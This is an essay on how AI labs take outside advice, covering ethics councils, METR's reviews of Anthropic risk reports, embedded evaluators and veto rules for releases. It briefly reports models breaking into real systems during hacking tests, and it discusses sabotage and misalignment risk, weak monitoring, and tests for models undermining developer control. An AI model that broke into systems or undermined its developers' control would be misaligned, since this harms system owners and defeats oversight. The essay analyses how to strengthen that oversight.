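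Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues also interviewed technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found more practical obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, so an ethical concern looked like a delay. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations separated ethics staff from colleagues whose trust they had won. People who raised problems anyway took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

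Interviews can't show how common these obstacles are, and people whose job is ethics may overestimate how often their colleagues should have listened. Still, the findings match the councils' experience fairly well. A reorganisation ended DeepMind's panel, and Altman announced a product that members of OpenAI's well-being council would oppose a few hours after the company created the council.

A company can address part of this by consulting the council while a product is still being planned, and by requiring the executive in charge to respond to its advice in writing before launch. Speed is a harder problem. Axon's board took about a year to consider one pilot, while a leading lab releases several models a year. A council would therefore do better to advise in advance on kinds of use, such as erotica, military targeting or companions for children. The lab could then apply that advice to each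 new model without waiting for the next meeting.

### Is it ethics washing?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses an ethics council mainly for publicity or to keep regulators away, and their suspicion is often reasonable. In April 2025 OpenAI appointed a temporary commission of well-known figures to advise on its charitable work, while it needed California's attorney general to approve its restructuring. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the commission could help OpenAI's credibility. The commission later said publicly that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that the nonprofit should stay in control, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. This was independent advice, but OpenAI lost little by accepting it because it had already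 promised in May to keep the nonprofit in control.

A company's motives are hard to establish, and it may want both good advice and good publicity. Its response to inconvenient advice is easier to examine.

| Council | Asked about | Could see | Advice | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Hard cases under its AI principles | Not specified | None | Ended the council after nine days |
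| Axon's board | A pilot of Taser drones | Plans for the pilot | Against, by 8–4 | Announced a wider plan, then paused after nine resignations |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Anything in the health business | Nearly everything there, but not Alphabet's plans | Better evidence and more openness | Made several improvements; no panel after the reorganisation |
| Microsoft's internal reviewers | Sensitive sales and uses | Internal plans | Mostly unpublished | Says it refused or limited some sales |
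| Meta's Oversight Board | Posts, accounts and related policy | Partly what Meta supplies | Binding on single cases only | Must obey rulings but may reject policy advice |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Healthy use of its products | Not specified | Warned of harm from an erotic mode | Carried on, then postponed it |

Axon's 2019 decision to keep facial recognition off its cameras is the best evidence against the charge. Police forces wanted the technology, but Axon followed its ethics board's advice and left it off for six years. The board doesn't deserve all the credit, because a public backlash was also pushing other technology companies to stop selling facial recognition to police. But Axon moved early, and the board had given it a detailed argument for doing so. If Microsoft's account is accurate, its ethics committee also cost it sales.

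Axon's council could still inform the public after the company bypassed it in 2022. Its members could explain what they had advised and how Axon had bypassed them, and they later published their reasoning for legislators and other companies to use. OpenAI's well-being council may have given equally good advice, but the public learned of it only because someone talked to a newspaper. To rebut the charge of ethics washing, a company could let its council publish each recommendation and the company's answer once the product is out.

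Even a sincere council might do harm if legislators took it as a reason not to act. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop", since a company can always put profit ahead of non-binding advice. Huppert also wants stronger laws, but points out that they set only a minimum and that companies should have a reason to do better. Axon's board acted on both views by advising the company while also promoting legislation to control how police use licence plate readers.

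## What do outside reviewers add?

Outside reviewers include nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Labs also arrange tests by specialists. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model so they could test its hacking skill, tendency to deceive and ability to plan laboratory work.

These reviewers can only find something the lab missed and tell the decision-makers or the public; none of them can stop a release.

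Sometimes just preparing for a review turns up a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, before METR's reviewers had read anything, Anthropic was collecting records to share with them and found a set that the search had missed. These records contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

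### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's written risk arguments since 2025, enough times to assess whether the reviews came in time and whether they changed anything.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to do anything on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company described the exercise as practice for obligations it might face later. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, asked questions and received more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both sides revised their documents several times. METR agreed that the risk was low, although it suspected that Anthropic was overconfident about its monitoring.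 The review improved the argument, but customers were already using both models.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the 11 February version, and the other covered a revision METR received on 3 March. METR also explained how the two reviews differed, so readers can see what the revision settled.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. It thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and it noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably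 have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for about three months, METR's own tests had found the model incapable of such work, and nobody had reported otherwise.

That was reasonable in May, but nobody could have reasoned that way before the launch. A reviewer who had to answer in February would probably have told Anthropic that its case was not good enough. The company would then have had to find better evidence or release the model despite the reviewer's objection. The late review led to a milder verdict, whether or not anyone intended that.

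In its next risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Such reviews go out of date quickly, and Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, when METR's came out.

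On 5 November, after receiving much more unpublished data, METR published a review of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, an opinion Anthropic could have used in July.

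METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, but not very deeply. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and called the result preliminary.

| Published | What METR reviewed | Verdict | Before release? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
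| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk low | No | Anthropic revised its report during the review |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Risk very low, but evidence inadequate | No | METR expected Anthropic to update the report |
| September 2026 | Research ability of Mythos 5.1 | Preliminary assessment | Yes | None known |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report | Risk low, mainly because of limited capabilities | No | None known |
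| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August report | Risk low, but early warning threshold perhaps crossed | No | None known |

METR's only timely review was thin, and its more thorough ones came late. Nothing public suggests that any of them delayed a model. But the reviews did improve Anthropic's public arguments, and in them METR told outsiders how strong those arguments were, something Anthropic had less reason to do.

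The reviews also covered only the questions METR was asked to examine. According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure in the August report was that contractors had used Anthropic's models for 11 months without the filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Neither of METR's two reviews covered that section of the report.

### What a reviewer needs

To find out what a model can do, a tester needs a version without the usual safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack, the tester learns that the safeguards worked, but not how dangerous the model would be if someone got around them. METR (2026) received the finished model and a version it calls "railfree" for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers.

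A reviewer also needs the lab's unredacted documents. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its August risk report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the published evidence would conclude.

Staff can tell a reviewer which documents to ask for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, a problem no benchmark would have shown. An outside reviewer who talked to them that spring could have checked their claim.

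In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the safeguards. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out four weeks after the launch. Late publication matters less than late testing, because a lab can act on results that are still private. But late publication means the public can't tell what the lab knew when it decided to release the model.

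Labs have often kept some control over what reviewers publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could edit the summary on Mythos 5.1 and could have vetoed the October review. It did not use that veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften its wording without being asked, and readers would not be able to tell.

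### Who pays the reviewer?

An experiment on pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers changed this for a randomly chosen group from 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their measurements repeated.

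Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Emissions are also easier to measure than a model's honesty. Still, it is encouraging that the auditors' bias largely disappeared without anyone hiring more honest auditors.

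METR assessed Mythos 5.1 without payment, so Anthropic had no fee to withhold, but it could still refuse METR access to its next model. An evaluator that needs access to unreleased systems has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that make them and choose who evaluates them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of these people from an audit.

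The point about authority is correct, and METR's ties would look bad in any established profession. But its reviews don't seem designed to please Anthropic, since METR told the public that the company had miscounted a survey. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four risk report reviews in the table. That could be because the risk really was low, or because METR was free to criticise everything except the conclusion. Readers can't tell which explanation is right until METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

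Independence also wouldn't make up for weak methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A financial auditor checks accounts against existing rules, but METR's reviewers often have to work out what would count as good evidence while they are looking for it. A second reviewer who used different methods might therefore add more than a perfectly independent one who used the same tests as the lab.

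### Who decides whether there is a review?

Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic requires one only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. A highly capable model is one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

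Waiving the review makes some sense when the whole report is public, since any expert can then criticise it. The threshold for "highly capable" is harder to defend. It is very high, and a model could pose a serious risk well before it could replace an entire research staff. Anthropic also decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and METR's November review shows that outsiders may read the evidence on a related threshold differently. To Anthropic's credit, the reviews so far have gone further than the policy required, but the company could stop reviews of most models without breaking its rules.

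The rules on choosing reviewers are stricter. Reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic, and neither they nor their superiors may be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. Their organisation's success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic consults its board about the choice, and the trust must approve it. The reviewers receive everything the law allows and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment.

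OpenAI leaves more to its own judgment. Under the Preparedness Framework, it works with outside testers when it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and that suitable testers are available. It has used them often, and extensively for some models. But the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024 suggest that a company needs outside review when it is in a hurry, which is also when it is most tempted to skip an optional review.

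### Evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company should host a permanent team of outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

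Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. The company was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Six people from METR received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

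Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason, since an exact account of how AI speeds up research could show rivals how to do the same. But it leaves readers with little to check, so they now have to trust METR where they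 previously had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell the model, but it makes readers depend heavily on one small organisation.

OpenAI's version has been narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to restrict outsiders, and urged it to honour the promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners.

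The terms differ considerably between them:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access.
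- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, without pay, to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves its staff and decides on each request for more access. It has also barred Transluce from publishing results on models that are only in internal use.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Von Arx told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's reviewers also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way, though they may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

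Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to more employees. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a fair test of whether the pilot was a first step toward broader review or a substitute for it.

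Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes about access there too. Transluce's technical staff cannot halt a release, but the committee can, and it has no known technical staff of its own. If the committee reads the findings and acts on them, the review could have more effect than anything METR has published about Anthropic.

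Amodei's comparison with banks also suggests that evaluators could become too deferential to the labs they watch. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, what its supervisors had done wrong before the financial crisis. Staff told him that examiners had come to defer too much to the banks, and one said he had seen this happen within three weeks. Evaluators who work and eat lunch with a lab's researchers will learn much more than visitors do, but will also find it more awkward to embarrass them. Rotating the team would help, although each new member would need time to learn how the lab works.

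### Outside advice at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used outside reviewers for decades. Before deciding on a difficult drug or medical device, it often convenes a committee of independent doctors and scientists. They read the evidence, usually question the company and FDA staff in public, and vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared these votes with the agency's decisions in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (2019). The FDA departed from 22% of the recommendations. In about three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by refusing a product they had supported.

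So experts can have a good deal of influence even when their role is purely advisory, and an official who overrules them isn't always less cautious than they are. The figures don't show how often the committees changed the FDA's decisions, since the agency might have reached most of the same ones alone. The FDA also tends to convene committees for hard cases, so the 22% figure is weak evidence about routine ones.

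The FDA sometimes overrules its outside advisers, even on serious matters. In November 2020, 10 of 11 advisers voted that a key trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was not good enough to count as the main evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June. Three of the advisers resigned, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. Because the committee had voted in public, everyone could see that the agency had overruled it and could demand an explanation.

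An AI lab receives outside advice under very different conditions from the FDA. A company cannot legally sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, and it pays most of its application fee whether or not it succeeds. FDA officials earn nothing from a launch and are likely to be blamed for a harmful drug, which may explain why they usually err towards caution. A lab that receives advice from METR is both the manufacturer and the regulator. If it overruled its reviewers as often as the FDA does, most of its decisions to overrule them would probably be towards less caution.

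### Secrecy and delay

An AI lab could not simply copy the FDA's public hearings, because detailed test results on hacking or biological weapons might help an attacker, and some of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic might help a competitor. But a reviewer can publish a verdict, a list of what the company withheld and a statement of whether the missing material mattered, as METR did in November. Secrecy can justify limiting the full version to directors or a government agency, but it doesn't justify having no reviewer.

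Delay is a harder problem. The FDA normally aims to decide on a standard drug application within ten months, while the whole Astra episode took four weeks. A ten-month review of every model would cause a very large number of false stops, and the lab would have trained a successor before the review ended. But METR had ten business days to review Mythos 5.1, and could do little more than read Anthropic's answers and run a few tests.

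This is the best argument for evaluators who stay inside a lab. If they have followed a model through training, they already know its odd behaviour, the weak points of the monitoring and whom to ask, so a final check before launch might take days instead of months. They would still need those days, and neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires a lab to wait for an outside reviewer's answer before launch. A lab with six evaluators on site could therefore release its next model before they had finished their review.

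## How can many people be able to object without every release stalling?

A lab could make every launch wait until its safety team, directors and outside evaluators all agree. It would miss fewer dangers, but each extra person with a veto might also block a harmless model. How often that happens depends largely on how the lab combines their objections.

### How a decision rule trades one error for the other

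In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising people who sometimes make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers both approve it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and they judge independently. The hierarchy releases 81% of the safe models and 9% of the dangerous ones, while the polyarchy releases 99% and 51%. The 1985 draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* shows that if each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the polyarchy's chance of accepting it is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*). This holds for both good and bad projects, so each structure makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

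Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees in which a project needs a minimum number of approvals. Suppose a lab has three independent reviewers who each flag 70% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones, and 10 in every 100 releases are dangerous. These figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for any lab.

| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped | Missed dangers per 100 releases | False stops per 100 releases |
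|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can veto | 97.3% | 27.1% | 0.3 | 24.4 |
| Two of the three must object | 78.4% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| All three must object | 34.3% | 0.1% | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| Any one can impose a hold, then a fresh review decides | 87.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Suppose three reviewers each have a veto, and each independently misses 30% of dangerous models. A dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the reviewers also block more than a quarter of safe models, because a safe model has to get past all three too. A company would probably soon respond by abolishing the vetoes or appointing reviewers who never use them.

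Requiring two objections prevents most false stops but misses more than a fifth of the dangers. If all three have to object, the lab misses about two-thirds of them. Executives who listen to their safety staff only when the staff all agree are in effect following this second rule, though few labs would write it down.

Under the hold rule, a fresh reviewer with more time confirms 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the false alarms. Out of 100 releases, the lab holds about 34 and stops about 11, of which nearly nine are dangerous. This rule leads to slightly fewer false stops than the two-of-three rule and far fewer missed dangers.

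Part of this gain comes from adding another review, which takes time, and part comes from the quality of that review. If the fresh reviewer were no better than the first three, the hold would catch only 68% of dangers, and the lab would do better with a majority vote. If the lab instead gave every release the thorough review and dropped the other reviewers, it would catch 90% of the dangers, but it would block nine safe models instead of two or three and need 100 thorough reviews instead of 34. With a hold, the best reviewers spend time only on releases where someone has already noticed a problem.

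In principle a lab could do better still with more reviewers. According to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), enough fallible people in the right arrangement can make perfect decisions if they do better than chance, and only the cost prevents it. Nine reviewers like these three, with four objections needed to stop a release, would catch 97.5% of the dangers and block fewer than 1% of the safe models. But the lab would have to find nine people whose mistakes were unrelated.

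### Three people reading the same report

In the extreme case, reviewers who all rely on the same test results always agree, so it makes no difference whether the lab requires one objection, two or three. The veto then stops 70% of dangerous releases and 10% of safe ones, as a single reviewer would. The hold stops 63% of dangerous releases and 1% of safe ones, but only if the fresh reviewer has separate evidence. Otherwise that reviewer will repeat the first three reviewers' mistakes.

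Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Three colleagues who read the same safety report are probably closer to one reviewer than to three, so a lab gains more from a second source of evidence than from a fourth reader. One reviewer could run new tests, another could read the raw transcripts and a third could interview the staff who trained the model. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations of GPT-6 Astra and got a more worrying result than OpenAI did in its tests.

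Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers pass on only a yes or a no. In practice, reviewers would talk and share their findings, but a confident colleague could then lead everyone into the same mistake. Reviewers can reduce that risk by writing down their judgments before they meet.

### When is a stricter rule worth it?

In the example, exactly one of the three reviewers objects to about 24 releases in every 100, of which roughly 22 are safe and two are dangerous. The two-of-three rule allows all of these releases, while the individual veto stops them all. So the veto is better only if missing a danger is at least 12 times as bad as blocking a safe model. By the same reasoning, a lab should require all three reviewers to object before stopping a release only if missing a danger is at most about half as bad as blocking a safe model.

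The hold is a middle option between the majority vote and the veto. Suppose each hold is a tenth as bad as a false stop. Then the majority vote is better than the hold when a missed danger is less than about four times as bad as a false stop, the hold is best between about four and 19 times, and the veto is best above that.

The case for giving everyone a veto depends on both how bad a disaster would be and how rare it is. An attack that killed thousands of people would be far more than 19 times as bad as a month's delay, but such disasters should also be much rarer than one release in ten. Sah and Stiglitz combine the two in one ratio, the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones. If only one release in 1,000 were dangerous, the missed danger would have to be more than 2,000 times as bad as a false stop before the veto did better than the hold. That may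 be true of the worst cases, but it would be hard to show for any particular model.

A lab can use different rules for different kinds of release. It might give every reviewer a veto over publishing weights, which can't be undone, but require only a majority vote for a trial with 50 trusted customers.

### How long do reviews take?

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. At first only organisations in a special access programme could use it, and other paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ordinary testing would have taken some of those 27 days anyway, so the warning probably delayed the release by less than that.

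A lab that releases five models a year and holds a third of them would have one or two holds a year. If each lasted two weeks, the delays would add up to about 24 days a year, or 46 days if each lasted as long as Astra's. That would be a real burden, but the lab could still release models.

The order of the reviews also matters. Three reviewers who need ten days each will finish in ten days if they work at the same time, but in 30 if each waits for the one before. Working in sequence saves effort because later reviewers never see what an earlier one has rejected, but Sah and Stiglitz point out that it also causes the longest delays.

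Research ethics boards, which approve studies on people at American hospitals and universities, show how badly a process can stall when many groups can object. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) describes seeking approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took between 52 and 798 days per site, with a median of 286. One site exempted the study from review, 31 gave it a quick review, ten insisted on a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites sent the paperwork back at least once, but only 12% wanted any change to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the rest wanted different wording in the consent form.

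That was a single study in one health system, and many multi-site American studies now need only one board's approval. Still, it illustrates what happens when many reviewers can each block a project without a deadline. The reviewers disagreed widely about the same document, and most of the delay had little to do with protecting anyone. A hold that expires unless someone renews it would have avoided much of that delay, since few people would formally renew an objection to a sentence in a form.

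### Do people overuse a power to stop work?

Staff who can stop a release may rarely do so if they distrust managers, even though executives may fear constant stoppages. Workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the line-stop cord about 2,000 times a week, according to a 2007 BBC story retold in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan with similar cords pulled them twice a week. Ford is very unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Ford's finance department had also warned that it might abolish the team leaders who responded when workers pulled the cord if those leaders did not prove their worth.

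Toyota can handle so many cord pulls because it employs people to answer them. Its Takaota plant had about one team leader for every eight workers, according to Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012). A lab that wanted quick reviews would similarly need experienced people whose workload let them stop and review an objection.

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted Toyota's system so that any employee could raise a patient safety alert. In Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, one of those involved recalls that the fear "was that we would never get the line started again". The chief executive, Gary Kaplan, had executives respond to the alerts in person to show that the hospital took them seriously. Staff had raised 50,000 alerts by September 2014, and the hospital kept running. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*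 reports that the hospital set a target of 1,000 alerts a month.

The institute also reports that liability claims against the hospital fell by 74% between 2005 and 2015. The hospital's own institute is not a neutral source, and many other things changed in those ten years, so the alerts may account for only part of the drop. The figures are better evidence that a hospital can keep running while receiving thousands of objections than that the alerts reduced claims.

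Swedish law has something close to a hold. Safety representatives, whom unions usually appoint from among the staff, may stop work that poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health, according to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. The stop lasts until the authority decides, and the representative is not liable for any losses it causes. The paper workers' union, Pappers, provides a form for this, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024), on which the representative describes the danger, suggests a remedy and records management's response.

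Sweden has about 96,000 of these representatives. In focus groups for a report by the same authority (Arbetsmiljöverket, *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud*, 2024), union members said that fear of falling out with managers and colleagues put people off taking the job. Legal protection against having to pay for a stop evidently doesn't remove the social pressure. That pressure could easily be worse at an AI lab, where there are far fewer colleagues and everyone is waiting for a launch.

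### Would a careful lab lose to careless ones?

Even a short delay may matter if competitors don't wait. Sah and Stiglitz give the example of a patent race, in which whoever finishes second may get nothing. If a careful AI lab is always late, its customers, investors and researchers may move to careless rivals, and more people will use models that nobody has checked properly. The careful lab would also have less influence on how the rest of the industry behaves.

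AI labs are under real pressure not to delay releases. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios. When Astra came out, Semafor described OpenAI as "striving to regain the initiative in the AI race".

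But a lab would have to lose many customers before its caution did more harm than good. Suppose the harm a model does is proportional to how many people use it. In the earlier example, the hold stops 87.6% of dangerous releases and the majority vote stops 78.4%. If the hold made a tenth of the lab's customers switch to a rival that checked nothing, the two rules would protect about the same number of people (0.9 × 87.6% is 78.8%). The majority vote would be safer only if the loss were bigger, and having no checks would never be safer than the hold, however many customers left. A leading lab seems unlikely to lose a tenth of its customers for good over a few weeks' delay, since those who switch to a rival's model can switch back.

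This calculation is less reassuring for AI that improves itself, because a small lead might keep growing, as in a patent race. It also doesn't apply if a single careless release could cause a catastrophe, but the careful lab's market share wouldn't protect anyone in that case either. The danger from rivals is then a good reason for rules that bind every lab, but a poor reason for one lab to drop its checks.

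A lab that wants to stay ahead because it is careful has to actually be careful at some point. A rival will nearly always be close behind, so if competition justifies skipping one hold on a release, it will also justify skipping the next.

Caution may also have some commercial benefits, such as keeping researchers who would otherwise leave. After delaying Astra, OpenAI still held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that labs need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it voluntarily or are required to. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how much time they take will depend partly on market pressure. A minimum review period for all leading labs would reduce that pressure, because none of them would fall behind the others by waiting.

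### Too many alarms

About 24 of the 34 holds in the example are false alarms. If only one release in 100 were dangerous, about 27 of the 28 holds would be false alarms. People who keep answering false alarms may stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more alarms needing no action a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

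One or two holds a year won't tire anyone in this way, but a lab's automatic monitors might. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before continuing. Users who have to do this frequently will probably start approving actions without reading them.

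Holds could also become too common, because reviewers who know that an objection only starts another review may object on weaker grounds. If each reviewer flagged 85% of dangerous releases and 25% of safe ones, the lab would hold 62 releases in 100 instead of 34. It would catch about 90% of dangerous releases, only slightly more than before, but its false stops would more than double. This calculation leaves out the possibility that overworked second reviewers would do a worse job.

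A lab can discourage vague objections by asking for a specific reason and a test that could settle the matter, as the Swedish form asks for a danger and a remedy. It can also count how many holds the second review confirms. Punishing false alarms would reduce them faster, but the lab might end up like Ford's plant, where workers hardly ever pulled the cord.

### When everyone is responsible

Reviewers may also become less careful because they know others are checking. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

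Professional reviewers have a clear duty that those students did not, so the effect on them may be smaller. But it would not have to be very large to cancel the benefit of having several reviewers. If three independent reviewers each caught only a third of dangerous releases because they relied on the others, giving each a veto would catch about 70%, which is no more than one conscientious reviewer would catch alone.

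Shared decisions also make it harder to hold anyone to account. In their 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz mention the common complaint that collective decisions in bureaucracies make it difficult to reward or punish individual officials. If a model did serious damage, the executive responsible for it could say that three reviewers had approved it, and each reviewer could say that the other two had approved it as well.

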